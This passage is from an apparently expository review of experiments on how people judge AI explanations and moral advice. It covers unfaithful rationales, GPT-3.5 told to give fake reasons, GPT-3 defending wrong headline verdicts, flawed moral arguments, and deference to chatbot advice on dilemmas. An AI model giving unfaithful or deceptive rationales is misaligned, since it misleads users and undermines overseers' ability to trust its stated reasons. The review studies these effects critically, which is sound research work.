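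Take the model from the first section, which gave the ventilator to Anna because she was younger than Bernard. Its rationale could go wrong in any of these ways:

- A rationale is *false* if it gets the facts wrong. The model might write that Bernard came in at noon, when he came in at eleven.
- A rationale is *flawed* if its reasons do not support the verdict, even if they are true. "Both patients came in before lunch, so Anna should have the ventilator" is an example.
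- A rationale is *unfaithful* if its reasons are not what produced the verdict. The reason about the queue gets the facts right and supports the verdict, but this model went by age.

The nurse can catch a false rationale by checking the ward's records and a flawed one by reading carefully, but neither method reveals an unfaithful one. Another model that really did base its verdict on the queue could give the same reason word for word, and nobody could tell the two models apart from those replies alone.

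Readers cannot detect unfaithfulness directly from a single rationale. They might detect signs of it if rationales that misreport what produced the verdict also tend to be odd, irrelevant or badly argued. To isolate the effect of unfaithfulness, a researcher would need to compare faithful and unfaithful rationales that are equally true, well argued and convincing. None of the experiments below made that comparison. Palod and colleagues compared an explanation that could not be faithful with the model's own trace, but the two texts also differed in length, style and purpose.

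### Highlighting the wrong words

*How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust in AI* (Papenmeier, Englebienne and Seifert, 2019) comes closest to testing this, though it didn't use a chatbot. Its program marked tweets as offensive or not offensive and explained each decision by highlighting four words of the tweet. The faithful version highlighted the words that most influenced the decision, while the unfaithful version highlighted four words at random.

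They also checked that the two versions differed in faithfulness by deleting everything except the highlighted words and running the program again. It reached the same decision at least 97% of the time with the faithful highlights and 72% to 77% of the time with the random ones. Guessing would give 50%.

The researchers had three versions of the program, which were right 97%, 76% and 3% of the time (they trained the last one on reversed labels). Each participant labelled 15 tweets alone, then labelled the same 15 with the program's decisions on display, and finally filled in a trust questionnaire. After exclusions, 286 people remained. Their average trust ratings were:

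| Accuracy of the program | Faithful highlights | Random highlights | No highlights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 97% | 2.7 | 2.7 | 3.0 |
| 76% | 2.6 | 2.2 | 2.6 |
| 3% | 1.9 | 2.0 | 2.0 |

Random highlights lowered trust compared with faithful ones only when the program was right 76% of the time. With the best program, people rated faithful and random highlights the same.

Papenmeier and colleagues found a different pattern in people's behaviour when they counted how often someone gave up a correct label for the program's wrong one. With the best program, this happened 36% of the time with faithful highlights, 17% with random highlights and 6% with none, so the faithful explanations misled people most. These figures are uncertain because the best program made about one mistake in each set of 15 tweets, which gave each person about one chance to be misled, and each group had only about 32 people.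 With the two weaker programs, the highlights made almost no difference.

The bigger problem is that the random highlights were nonsense as well as unfaithful. If a program marks a tweet as offensive and highlights "my" and "Tuesday", a reader can see that something is wrong without knowing anything about the program. Papenmeier and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and leave to future research whether people also accept explanations that look meaningful but are unfaithful. Spillner and colleagues used bogus explanations of that kind in their Eurovision study, but compared them with no explanation rather than with faithful ones.

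### Telling a model to lie about its reasons

In *Why Would You Suggest That?*, Sharma, Siu and colleagues (2024) tried to get unfaithful explanations by asking OpenAI's GPT-3.5 for them. Their 99 participants imagined being news reporters who needed a headline for an article. They saw eleven suggestions one at a time, ten based on GPT-3.5's output and one by the journalist who wrote the article. Most came with reasons, and in two cases the researchers had told the model to give false ones. One prompt asked for a headline followed by a "completely fake explanation", different from the logic the model had followed. The other gave the model a set of unrelated headlines and asked it to pretend that they had guided its choice.

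Participants rated each suggestion from 1 to 5 on the statement "I trust this assistant". The average was close to 4, and the kind of explanation made no significant difference (p = 0.60). It also made no significant difference to ratings of whether the suggestion made sense or was useful. When participants then ranked small groups of the suggestions side by side, they put the deliberately false justifications clearly below the ordinary ones, but above suggestions that gave no reasons and only claimed that the assistant had thought deeply.

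Sharma and colleagues conclude that people can identify misleading replies by comparing them but are poor at catching deception when they see only one reply. The ratings of individual suggestions are consistent with this, although they bunched near the top of the scale, which left little room for differences to show. Participants could even have compared the suggestions from memory, since they saw all eleven for the same article in a row.

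The rankings are harder to interpret, because the researchers varied an instruction and never measured faithfulness. They assumed that GPT-3.5's ordinary explanations reflected how it had chosen the headline, and they name this as a key limitation. The fake condition similarly assumes that GPT-3.5 had some access to its real reasons, because it needed that to give an explanation that differed from them. If it had no access, both explanations were invented. Participants may have ranked the fake one lower simply because it sounded worse. The explanation built on unrelated headlines was probably easy to spot for the same reason. This experiment therefore doesn't show that side-by-side comparison exposes unfaithful explanations, though it may still be a useful remedy.

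### Good reasons for a false headline

Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2025), in *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs*, varied whether the AI defended the right answer. Their 589 participants each rated 20 news headlines from 1 ("definitely false") to 5 ("definitely true"), saw an AI's verdict on each, and could then revise the rating. Roughly half of the verdicts were wrong. About half the participants saw only a label, "This is TRUE" or "This is FALSE", while the others also saw an explanation.

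To produce the explanations, the researchers had GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, complete the sentences "This is TRUE because…" and "This is FALSE because…" for each headline. They call an explanation *deceptive* if it defends the wrong verdict and *honest* if it defends the right one. Neither word refers to faithfulness. The researchers chose the verdicts themselves, so both kinds of explanation were post-hoc, and the model had made no decision that they could describe.

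A wrong label alone raised belief in false headlines by 0.71 points and lowered belief in true ones by 1.72. Adding a deceptive explanation raised belief in false headlines by another 0.32 points and lowered belief in true ones by another 0.72. In both cases, the label accounted for about 70% of the combined shift. Readers as a group did not see through the explanations, which left them further from the truth than the wrong label alone did.

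The paper's title makes a stronger claim, that deceptive explanations change beliefs more often than honest ones. People moved further after deceptive explanations than after honest ones, by 0.40 points on true headlines and 0.29 on false ones. But the researchers had not planned this comparison, and it measures the size of the change in either direction. Someone who already rates a true headline at 4 can move only one point towards an honest explanation but three points towards a deceptive one. If people started out leaning towards the right answer, deceptive explanations had more room to move them.

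*Deceptive AI Systems That Give Explanations Are More Convincing Than Honest AI* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of the paper, also covers 610 people who rated trivia statements, and includes them in its totals of 1,192 people and 23,840 ratings. On trivia, deceptive explanations had no measurable effect beyond that of the wrong label. The label alone moved ratings of true statements by 2.57 points, a large shift that left little for an explanation to add. Danry and colleagues suggest instead that people care less about trivia and so need less persuading.

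The trivia items also show how hard it is to control whether an explanation is true. One example in the paper treats "The black box in a plane is black" as a true statement. The "deceptive" explanation correctly describes the box as bright orange, and the "honest" one describes it as matte black. If participants saw this item as printed, the explanation that the researchers counted as honest misled them.

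### Did readers notice bad logic?

The earlier version contains the more encouraging result. The researchers sorted the explanations into logically *valid* ones, which would guarantee that the AI's verdict was right if they were true, and *invalid* ones, which would not. People believed a false headline 0.35 points less (p = 0.02) when the deceptive explanation for it was invalid. Danry and colleagues see this as a reason to teach critical thinking.

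Readers did not show the same skill with true headlines. If they saw through invalid arguments that a true headline was false, they should have believed the headline more than when the argument was valid. Instead, they believed it 0.31 points less, though that difference could be chance (p = 0.13). The result for false headlines also rests on few texts, because the study used only 28 headlines in all, each with one deceptive explanation. The analysis treats all ratings as independent, although each person gave 20, so the p-value of 0.02 is probably too low.

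Judging from the texts, readers may have noticed whether an explanation was on topic rather than whether it was logically valid. One false headline said Elon Musk had offered to buy Facebook in order to delete it. The explanation counted as valid because it stated that Musk had offered to buy Facebook, which repeats most of the headline. For another false headline, about Michelle Obama filing for divorce, the invalid explanation was a quotation about whether to vote for Hillary Clinton. A reader can reject that without any training in logic because it is about a different subject.

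The researchers also had GPT-4 estimate how readers would see each deceptive explanation. People's views shifted more when the explanation seemed to support the AI's verdict, but the believability of its individual claims made no significant difference. Readers who judge an explanation by how well it supports the verdict would easily accept an unfaithful one that fits.

People who scored higher on a test of reflective thinking were no better at resisting deceptive explanations. People who rated themselves as knowledgeable about a false headline believed it slightly more after reading a deceptive explanation (0.18 points). Danry and colleagues suspect overconfidence, but the effect is small, and they did not measure how much these people knew.

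### Errors in moral arguments

News headlines are true or false, so a reader who knows the facts can reject a wrong verdict however it is explained. *Critical or Compliant?* (Park, Deng and colleagues, 2025) tested moral judgments instead, using 400 scenarios from a collection that labels the conduct shown as acceptable or unacceptable. Each scenario was a picture with a short description. GPT-4V, a model that can read images, wrote step-by-step rationales for each one. One version of the AI agreed with the collection's label and another disagreed.

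The researchers left some rationales intact and damaged others by removing a sentence the argument needed, rewriting a sentence to contradict the rest, or adding a detail that was not in the picture or the description. Each of 800 participants saw one scenario with one rationale and one verdict. They said whether the reasoning contained an error, how much they agreed with the verdict, and whether they would trust the system with similar judgments.

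| Rationale | Readers who reported an error | Agreement with the verdict (1–7) | Trust (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No error | 15.5% | 4.21 | 3.23 |
| Missing step | 39.4% | 4.00 | 2.86 |
| Contradiction | 69.0% | 3.52 | 2.33 |
| Invented detail | 66.3% | 3.38 | 2.22 |

Readers caught most contradictions and invented details, and trusted the AI about a point less when a rationale contained one. They did better than Park and colleagues' abstract suggests when it says that people often equate trust with agreement "regardless of flaws" in the reasoning. Only 39.4% of readers reported an error when a step was missing, and the share who actually noticed the missing step is lower, since 15.5% reported an error where there was none. The researchers also asked readers directly whether there was an error, which chatbots don't do, so people reading ordinary replies probably notice less.

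Readers of the damaged rationales who reported an error gave an average agreement of 3.30 and trust of 1.99. Those who missed the error averaged 4.08 and 3.12, almost the same as readers of rationales with no error. The researchers could not assign people to spot errors, so the effect of spotting one on trust is uncertain. Part of the gap is probably due to people finding errors in arguments whose conclusions they dislike.

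Readers scrutinise an argument least when they already agree with its conclusion. When the AI's verdict matched the collection's label, 4% of readers reported an error in a flawless rationale, and average agreement was 5.86. When the verdict went against the label, 27% reported an error, and average agreement was 2.54. Readers also caught more real errors when the verdict went against the label, reporting 82% of contradictions compared with 55% when it matched. The extra suspicion is partly reasonable, since someone who is sure that a conclusion is wrong has grounds to suspect the argument for it.

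Park and colleagues also varied the tone of the rationales by adding words such as "might" and "perhaps" or "definitely" and "without doubt". Readers reported errors in 50.4% of hedged rationales, 47.0% of neutral ones and 40.5% of confident ones. Agreement and trust hardly changed. The researchers conclude that a confident tone suppresses scrutiny, and their statistical model supports a modest effect (p < 0.05). However, these averages fit the rest of the data only if they include the flawless rationales, so part of the drop could come from readers of confident rationales reporting fewer errors that don't exist, which would be an improvement.

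Like people, AI models had more trouble noticing missing steps than contradictions. When the researchers asked six models whether the rationales contained an error, the models caught 30% to 68% of the missing steps and 70% to 94% of the contradictions. To notice a missing step, a reader has to work out what should have been there, whereas a contradiction is visible in the text.

Park and colleagues add that missing steps are the most common error in the rationales that models produce in practice, which would make the weakness more serious. The evidence for this is poor because they relied on a model to find the errors. With the same instructions, that model also flagged errors in 20% of rationales that people had checked and found flawless. In one follow-up test, it flagged errors in 19% to 26% of GPT-5.2's rationales, and most of those could be false alarms.

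### A missing step and a hidden cause

The 39.4% may not be the rate at which people notice unfaithful moral reasoning, although the two kinds of rationale are similar. A rationale with a missing step leaves something out, as does one that fails the test in the first section by omitting the feature that made the difference.

But Park and colleagues removed a sentence that the argument needed, so a careful reader could find the gap without knowing anything about the model. An explanation can hide a cause of the verdict without leaving a gap in the argument. The argument from the queue omits Anna's age but has all its steps: Anna and Bernard have equal need, Anna came in first, and the fair rule is first come, first served, so Anna should have the ventilator.

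A faithful rationale can also leave out a premise. "Anna is younger, so she should have the ventilator" doesn't state that remaining years of life ought to count, yet it reports exactly what drove this model. People often skip such steps when they think the listener will supply them. Park and colleagues accept that some of their participants may have thought the missing step too obvious to mention. A missing step therefore doesn't show that the model is hiding anything, and readers who accept an explanation without it aren't always being careless.

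The flawless rationales are a better guide to how readers would judge an unfaithful but complete argument. The researchers had GPT-4V write 800 of them, one for each of the two verdicts in each of the 400 scenarios, and replaced any that failed a check by human annotators. Since GPT-4V could produce an argument without visible errors for either verdict, such an argument is poor evidence of what produced the verdict. When the verdict was also the one most people would expect, 96% of readers found nothing wrong with the reasoning. About as many would probably find nothing wrong with an equally complete unfaithful rationale, because it gives them nothing more to object to.

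## On moral dilemmas, do people follow the reasons or the recommendation?

Most readers find nothing wrong with a complete argument for a verdict they expected, but they might have accepted the verdict without the argument. Two large experiments on moral dilemmas compared a recommendation alone with a recommendation plus reasons. In both, the reasons made no reliable difference to what people judged right, but people thought better of the advice when it included reasons.

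### Measuring influence without an answer key

Researchers can measure how much an AI's recommendation influences people in the ventilator case, even though there is no answer key for scoring their choices. They can randomly split nurses into two groups, tell one that the AI recommends Anna and the other that it recommends Bernard, and then ask everyone who should get the ventilator. If 75% of the first group and 45% of the second choose Anna, the 30-point gap measures the advice's influence, because the groups differ only in the advice they received.

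Some of that influence must be unwelcome, whichever patient has the better claim. If Anna does, the advice misled some nurses in the second group, and if Bernard does, it misled some in the first. If neither does, some nurses now hold a moral view because of the researchers' coin toss. The method can't identify which nurses relied on the AI too much. It also doesn't show that any of them was unreasonable, because they didn't know about the coin toss, and a person who is torn may sensibly give some weight to an adviser's opinion.

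To separate the effect of the reasons from that of the recommendation, researchers also have to vary the reasons, giving some people the recommendation with good reasons, some with none, and ideally some with terrible ones. Good reasons should move people further than none if they judge the reasons for themselves, but including reasons should matter little if they defer to the adviser. Many people probably give some weight to the argument and some to the fact that the adviser took a side.

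A group that gets no advice also helps, because only a comparison with that group shows which of the two opposite recommendations shifted people's judgments. Most of the experiments below lack such a group.

### A stranger on a bridge

For *ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment* (2023), Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl asked ChatGPT in December 2022, two weeks after its release, whether it is right to sacrifice one person to save five. They worded the question in several ways, and some answers argued for the sacrifice while others argued against it. They kept three of each and showed one answer to each of 1,851 Americans before asking them to judge a trolley dilemma. In the switch version, the usual one, you can save the five by diverting the trolley toward one other person. In the bridge version, you can save them only by pushing a large stranger off a bridge into the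 trolley's path. Most people approve of diverting the trolley and disapprove of pushing the stranger.

The advice shifted judgments in both dilemmas and reversed the majority view in the bridge dilemma. It did so whether the researchers attributed it to ChatGPT or to a moral adviser. Advice attributed to the adviser seemed to have somewhat more influence in the bridge dilemma, but the difference was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.054).

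These results come from the 767 participants (41%) who could say afterwards who had advised them and what the advice was. Krügel and colleagues planned this exclusion in advance, which makes sense if the aim is to study people who took in the advice. But people who didn't notice the advice can't have followed it, so the effect on everyone who was shown it was probably smaller.

Eighty percent of participants said they would have made the same judgment without advice, but they can't all have been right. Participants were randomly assigned their advice, so accurate reports of what they would have thought without it should have been about the same in every group. Instead, the reports differed according to the advice, in most cases as much as the judgments did. Only 67% thought the other participants would have made the same judgments without advice, and 79% considered themselves more ethical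 than the others.

Every answer in that experiment came with an argument, so it could not show whether the arguments mattered. The same team ran the missing comparison in May 2023 and published it as *Justification optional* (2026). This time 1,269 people judged the bridge dilemma only. The advice was either to push or not to push, it came with a short argument or as a bare recommendation, and the source was either ChatGPT or a moral adviser, which makes eight groups. The preprint, *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (2025), gives the shares who thought it right to push. For the four groups that ChatGPT advised, they were:

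| ChatGPT's advice | With an argument | Bare recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| Push the stranger | 70% | 77% |
| Don't push | 27% | 23% |
| Gap | 43 points | 54 points |

A bare recommendation shifted people's judgments at least as much as one with an argument. The pattern was the same when the advice came from the moral adviser, so it doesn't seem to depend on how people regard chatbots. There was no group without advice, but since most people disapprove of pushing, the advice to push probably accounted for most of the effect.

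The figures also limit how much the arguments could have increased people's willingness to follow the advice. Averaged over both kinds of advice, people followed ChatGPT 5.5 points less often when it gave an argument. If the eight groups were of equal size, the margin of error is roughly 7 points either way, so the effect could be anything from a 12-point fall to a 1-point rise. On factual questions, Kim and colleagues found that an explanation raised agreement with right answers by 11 points, an increase too large to fit easily with the bridge results.

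However, the arguments were not strong. Krügel and colleagues described those in their earlier experiment as "well-phrased but not particularly deep". The description of the bridge dilemma also tells readers that five lives are at stake and that saving them means killing a man with their own hands. These are the main considerations on each side, so a short argument for either option may have told readers little new.

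### An uncle, a laptop and a bad adviser

*People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly* (Landes, Francis and Everett, 2026) used everyday conflicts instead of rare dilemmas such as whether to push a stranger off a bridge. In one, somebody has agreed to sell an old laptop to an uncle for $200 and then finds that it would sell for $300 online. OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote four sentences of advice for each side. The altruistic advice was to keep the promise, for the sake of trust and integrity. The selfish advice was to take the $300, since the extra money would be useful and the uncle would likely understand.

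In their first study, 189 participants in the UK each read advice on six dilemmas and marked what should be done on a 100-point slider. Those who got selfish advice placed their answers about 13 points closer to the selfish end than those who got altruistic advice. The researchers attributed the advice either to ChatGPT or to Frederick Shields, "who holds a PhD in philosophy". Participants rated the philosopher as more reliable, but the attribution did not significantly affect their judgments.

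Landes and colleagues conclude that the two advisers were equally persuasive. Their first study is too small to establish that alone, because by a rough calculation the margin of error on the difference between the advisers is about 11 points either way, nearly as large as the effect of the advice itself. Larger samples, including the 767 people in the trolley experiment, produced much the same result, which makes the claim more convincing.

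In the second study, 490 people judged either the laptop dilemma or one about a used car, tried out a chatbot called AdviceAI, which was actually GPT-4o, and then judged the same dilemma again with AdviceAI's advice shown. For about half the participants, the researchers had instructed the chatbot to give advice that looked useful but wasn't. When one participant in this group asked how to handle teammates who weren't doing their share of the work, it recommended daily interpretive dance sessions and at least three varieties of potted plants. On a scale from −50 to 50, this group rated the chatbot's advice at −33 on average, compared with 38 in the group that got sensible advice.

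On the final dilemma, both versions of AdviceAI gave the advice text from the first study, and it moved people about equally. Selfish and altruistic advice shifted people apart by about 24 points after the sensible conversations and 29 after the absurd ones, a difference within chance. Yet participants who had talked to the absurd version said they trusted AdviceAI less and would be less willing to follow its advice, even though they had just followed it.

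The size of these shifts probably doesn't carry over to everyday conflicts in general. Landes and colleagues picked the laptop and car dilemmas because advice on them had clearly moved people in the first study. Among participants who thought the advice came from an AI, it had a clear effect in only three of that study's six dilemmas.

The second study's results have two possible explanations. People may have weighed the reasons for themselves, since a good reason is still good when it comes from an unreliable source. Or they may have deferred to any reply that looked sensible, regardless of what had come before it.

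### Good reasons, filler and fortune-telling squirrels

The third study tried to decide between these explanations. Its 663 participants all talked to the sensible AdviceAI, and all of them then got the selfish recommendation, in one of three versions:

- One version used the same reasons as before, such as what the extra $100 could pay for.
- Another gave the recommendation followed by filler, a neutral restatement of the dilemma that made the text about as long as the others.
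- The third gave absurd reasons. It warned that laptops become sentient and might feel underappreciated at $200, and it cited fortune-telling squirrels.

The filler version moved people about 7 points towards the selfish option. The version with good reasons moved them about 10 points, calculated from the published average for the two groups combined. The absurd version moved them about 7 points the other way, towards keeping the promise. Landes and colleagues found no significant difference between good reasons and filler, and concluded that the recommendation, not the reasons, persuaded people.

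The figures don't fully support that conclusion. The reported statistics imply a margin of error of about 4 points either way on the difference between 10 and 7, so the good reasons may have added nothing or as much as 7 points, which would double the effect of the filler version. The researchers chose their sample size to detect a difference of a quarter of a standard deviation, which is nearly 9 points on this slider and larger than the shift the filler version produced.

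So the laptop study is weaker evidence than the bridge experiment against the reasons having an effect. Reasons were associated with slightly more persuasion in the laptop study and slightly less in the bridge experiment, as one would expect if their true effect were small or zero.

The filler also hints at a reason, because it ends by mentioning that an online sale could bring in $300, and the extra $100 is an obvious reason to sell online. Someone whose judgment shifted after reading it may have deferred to AdviceAI. Or the recommendation may have led her to reconsider the money and give it more weight, in which case she made up her own mind about a reason that was already there. The experiment doesn't show which happened. Finding out would take a dilemma in which the adviser knows of a consideration that the reader could not easily have thought of.

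Landes and colleagues had not predicted that absurd reasons would backfire, and they advise caution about the result. It makes sense, though, because an adviser whose best reason for selling is about squirrels makes the case for selling look weak. Absurd reasons for the recommendation itself eliminated the chatbot's influence, but in the second study, absurd answers to earlier questions did not reduce it at all. People seem to have judged each reply separately.

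This also limits what the old experiments on empty reasons can show. Readers may accept an uninformative reason because it contains nothing to object to, whereas a ridiculous one gives them cause to stop.

### A way out, or a quick check?

*Justification optional*, by Krügel and his co-authors, suggests that people follow advice on moral dilemmas because it offers an easy escape from an unpleasant choice. Advice without reasons offers this escape as well as advice with reasons, whether it comes from a human or a chatbot. On this view, chatbots did not create the problem, but they make it worse because they readily give advice on almost any subject.

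Landes and colleagues propose that people give an AI's moral recommendation a quick check and accept it if it "seems good enough" and nothing in the reply looks wrong. They compare this to looking over a chatbot's computer code for obvious problems and then trying it. They think this is a poor way to form moral views.

Both explanations could be right, since one is about why people want advice and the other about which advice they accept. The quick check better explains how people responded to the absurd reasons. People who only wanted an escape could have taken the squirrels' recommendation too, unless an escape helps only if it looks respectable. If people do want an escape, advice should matter most to those who find deciding painful, and in the dilemmas they find hardest.

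The first of these predictions has some support. In *Inconsistent advice by ChatGPT influences decision making in various areas*, Ikeda (2024) ran two studies with 1,925 people in total. Advice from ChatGPT and from an expert had similar effects, and both swayed people more if they scored high on "personal fear of invalidity", roughly a dread of making the wrong decision. This susceptibility was unrelated to their trust in AI. But advice did not influence every decision, and decisions based on negative emotions were especially resistant, even though these are presumably among the decisions people would most like somebody else to make.

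The evidence on hard dilemmas either counts against the idea that people follow advice to escape a difficult choice or is unusable. Wolff (2026), in *What Should (A)I Do?*, a dissertation at the University of Regensburg, gave 1,168 people, mostly students, nine choices of three kinds. Some involved no moral conflict, such as taking a train or a bus, some were moral but impersonal, and some were life-and-death dilemmas, such as deciding whom to sacrifice in a lifeboat. People followed advice about equally often in all three. If they were using it to escape difficult choices, they should have followed it more often in the life-and-death dilemmas than in the choices without moral conflict.

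Wolff also asked how easy each decision felt. The discussion chapter concludes that advice made the hardest dilemmas easier, but the results chapter reports that it made them feel less easy (p = 0.046). The two chapters also give opposite directions for the effect of participants' wisdom on ease. This suggests the scale was reversed somewhere in the analysis, although the methods chapter describes an ordinary scale from 1 (not at all) to 7 (very much). Until the contradiction is resolved, these ratings can't support either explanation.

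### Better ratings, same judgments

Reasons did not reliably change people's moral judgments, but they improved people's opinion of the advice. In the bridge experiment, people who followed the advice rated its plausibility at 4.31 on a scale from 0 to 6 when it came with an argument and 3.49 when it did not. In the laptop study, participants rated AdviceAI's trustworthiness and quality highest after good reasons, lower after filler and lowest after text about squirrels. They also said that the good reasons made them rethink their answers more than the filler did.

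The same split appeared in the other studies by Landes and colleagues. People rated the philosopher above ChatGPT, and the sensible chatbot above the one that recommended potted plants, and followed them all to about the same extent. In the second study, selfish advice moved people further than altruistic advice, even though they rated the chatbot lower for giving it. (They may simply have had more room to move, if most of them started nearer the altruistic end, as participants in the third study did.)

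Good reasons would therefore look effective in a study that collected only ratings, but almost irrelevant in one that collected only judgments. This is a reason not to use the many studies of explanations and trust that Atf and Lewis pooled to predict whether people will adopt an AI's moral verdicts.

Krügel and his co-authors suspect that the plausibility ratings are rationalisations after the fact. People first accept the advice as a way out of the dilemma, then use the argument, if there is one, to justify their choice. The ratings fit this account but don't prove it. They come only from people who followed the advice, and those who follow a bare recommendation may differ from those who follow an argued one. Comparing the ratings is therefore less reliable than comparing the judgments, where chance alone decided who read what.

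People's own reports of what influenced them are not much help. In the laptop study, participants in all three groups largely said, to the same degree, that AdviceAI had not affected their answers, although the average answer had shifted in each group. They also tended to deny that a recommendation is in itself a reason to change their minds. Changing the advice changed their verdicts, but they left the advice out of their accounts of why they had judged as they did, which is the same failure that the basic test for unfaithful rationales checks for in models.

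The fourth study in Wolff's dissertation seems to point the other way. People made a decision, saw advice and decided again, and those who found the advice helpful were more likely to have changed their minds. But someone who has just changed her mind because of advice has good reason to call it helpful. If ratings drive judgments, raising the ratings should change more minds. In the laptop study, good reasons did raise the ratings, but there was no detectable difference in judgments between good reasons and filler.

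In the laptop study, the researchers chose which side the chatbot would recommend and had GPT-4o write arguments for it, so the arguments could not have produced the recommendation. They still raised people's ratings of the chatbot. On a single question like this one, a plausible but unfaithful rationale probably does little more harm than the verdict alone. It may do more harm by improving the adviser's reputation, since people said they were more willing to follow AdviceAI's advice after good reasons than after filler. Landes and colleagues did not test whether people came back for more advice.

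### Short arguments on a few dilemmas

The bridge dilemma may also make people look more suggestible than they usually are. The first study in Wolff's dissertation is a useful comparison because it covered several dilemmas and included a group that got no advice. ChatGPT wrote the advice, which consisted of a recommendation and a short explanation. Wolff attributed it to an AI for some participants and to a moral expert for others, and randomised which option it favoured for each dilemma.

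Participants' choices matched the AI's advice 54.8% of the time and the expert's 54.1%, which Wolff describes as following the advice in more than half of the trials. But someone who ignored randomly chosen advice would still match it half the time. These rates correspond to a gap of roughly 8 to 10 points between people who got opposite advice, compared with 43 points in the bridge dilemma, where the advice also came with an argument. The samples, languages and wordings differed too, so the dilemma may not explain all of the difference, but the bridge result is not a sound estimate of how far AI advice moves moral judgments in general.

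Wolff's study included a group that received no advice, so it could also measure the effect of each kind of advice. Advice to respect a moral rule, such as not using one person to save others, raised the odds of choosing that option by 75% when it came from the AI and 78% when it came from the expert. Advice to choose whatever had the best outcome made no measurable difference from either source.

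Wolff suggests that the explanations may have been to blame, because an argument for sacrificing somebody draws attention to the harm. If so, a bare recommendation might have worked better, but the study didn't include any to test this. The bridge experiments give the idea little support, since in both of them most people accepted advice to push a man to his death when it came with an argument. In the second experiment the bare version did 7 points better, as Wolff's explanation predicts, but that difference could easily be chance.

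In Wolff's first study, people who scored higher on a wisdom questionnaire matched the advice slightly more often (p = 0.039). This is weak evidence about who is more open to advice, because the statistical model containing this result explained only about 0.1% of the variation in whether people followed advice.

The texts in all these experiments are also old and short by current standards. The bridge arguments date from 2023 at the latest, and the laptop arguments come from a version of GPT-4o released in August 2024. Participants read a few sentences once and could not question them. Landes and colleagues expect that moral advice may persuade people more in a real conversation, where the adviser can reply to the user's objections. Neither experiment tested such replies, which can raise points the user has not thought of. Nor did they test reasons that name a moral principle, for which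 there is a contrary result.

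## Does citing a moral principle make a verdict more persuasive?

A study in Moscow, the closest thing to a test of rationales that cite principles, had the contrary result. People heard a computer voice justify its answers with phrases such as "the principle of double effect".

Naming a principle could influence a reader in several ways. Suppose the model favours Anna because of her age but tells the nurse, "Under the principle of first come, first served, Anna should have the ventilator."

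- The nurse may treat the principle as a *reason*. She hadn't thought about the queue, she now does, and she decides how much it should count. The name itself adds little, since "Anna came in first" would have made the same point.
- She may treat it as a sign of *expertise*. An adviser that can name principles has presumably studied ethics, so she gives its verdict more weight, whether or not she follows the argument.
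- She may treat it as a sign that the AI *applied a rule* and did not exercise a preference of its own. People accept a referee's decision partly because they believe that the referee would have given it against either team.

When the principle doesn't fit the case, a reader who weighs it as a reason should notice and discount it, at least if she understands it. But a reader who takes it as a sign of expertise or rule-following may never check whether it fits. In the ventilator case, the impression of rule-following would also be false, because the model's verdict reflected a preference for the younger patient.

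### A computer voice that cites ethics

Venerina, Koch and colleagues (2026), in *A phenomenon of AI-conformity*, adapted the psychologist Solomon Asch's 1950s experiment, which found that many people will give an obviously wrong answer after hearing a group of actors give it. The team gave 165 people 18 trolley-type dilemmas, nearly all of which set one life against five. On 12 of them, the scripted answers went against what most people consider right.

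Participants were in one of four groups of about 41. A control group answered alone. Another group joined a video call with six actors, who all gave the scripted answer aloud. The other two groups heard the answers from what they believed was an autonomous AI, though a hidden operator was playing recordings in a robotic voice. One of these groups heard only the answers, while the other also heard one or two sentences that mentioned an ethical principle, such as "From the perspective of harm minimization, option B preserves more lives." Another of these explanations invoked double effect, the doctrine that causing a death as a side effect of doing good can be permissible even when causing the same death as a means would be wrong.

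Venerina and colleagues scored conformity with an index and write that lower values mean more conformity. The group with the human majority averaged 1.12, the group whose AI cited principles 1.23, and the group whose AI gave only answers 1.56. The gap between the two AI groups is large by the usual standards (0.80 standard deviations, p = 0.001). They conclude that an AI that gives reasons influences moral judgments about as much as a unanimous group of people does.

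The comparison with the human group is imprecise. The difference between 1.12 and 1.23 has a margin of error of about 0.3 either way, nearly as large as the gap between the two AI groups. The two sources may have had equal influence, or the human majority may have had much more.

### Closer to whose answers?

A more serious problem is that the index may not measure conformity. It is the average distance between a participant's answers and a set of "predicted" answers, described in the paper as derived from the control group. If the predicted answers are just the control group's answers, a low score means that a participant answered like someone who received no advice. That would be the opposite of conformity, because the researchers wrote the scripted answers to oppose the control group's.

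Suppose that, in the dilemma about pushing a stranger off a bridge, the control group rated pushing at 2 on the study's scale from 1 ("completely unacceptable") to 5 ("absolutely necessary"), and the AI's scripted answer was 4. Someone who goes along with the AI and answers 4 would score 2 if the index measures distance from the control group, and 0 if it measures distance from the scripted answer. On the first reading, answers without a principle moved people furthest, and citing a principle reduced the AI's influence.

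Venerina and colleagues may instead have produced the predicted answers by reversing the control group's. That would fit their description of a low score as agreement with the "predicted" solution, and their follow-up interviews also support it. People who heard bare answers tended to dismiss the AI. One called it "a soulless machine", and others supposed its developers hadn't finished training it. In the group that heard principles, one participant agreed that the AI knew more about morality than the participant did, and another thought it had "all these moral norms uploaded". But the researchers present the interviews as illustrations, not as a systematic analysis, so the interviews can't establish the direction of the index.

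The paper's methods section lists the share of scripted answers that people adopted as the main measure, which would have avoided the ambiguity, but the results give only the index. The methods section also describes the scripted answers as deontological (duty-based), while the discussion reports a shift towards utilitarian ones. The paper gives no index score for the control group, whose members must also have differed from one another, so nobody can tell how far any of the advice moved people.

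It is also unclear whether the index uses people's spoken answers or the ones they then wrote privately. This matters most for the human group, where 56% of spoken answers differed from the written ones, compared with 2.6% in the group that heard principles and 0.8% in the group that heard bare answers. Venerina and colleagues infer that the actors produced outward compliance while the reasoning AI changed people's minds. But people who were never persuaded also give the same answer twice, and answers differed least often in the bare-answer group, which the researchers believe kept its own opinions.

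### If the effect is real

If the index runs in the direction the researchers say, citing principles helped the AI a good deal, although giving reasons made no reliable difference in the bridge and laptop experiments. Differences in design could explain the discrepancy.

The most likely explanation is that the scripted answers in Moscow were strange. In the bridge and laptop experiments, the advice favoured options a sensible person might defend. In Moscow, people heard a machine give 12 unpopular answers out of 18, which makes the machine look broken without an explanation. A sentence about harm minimisation gives the listener another way to understand the answer. If people accept advice that passes a quick check, as Landes and colleagues suggest, perhaps only strange verdicts need a reason to pass.

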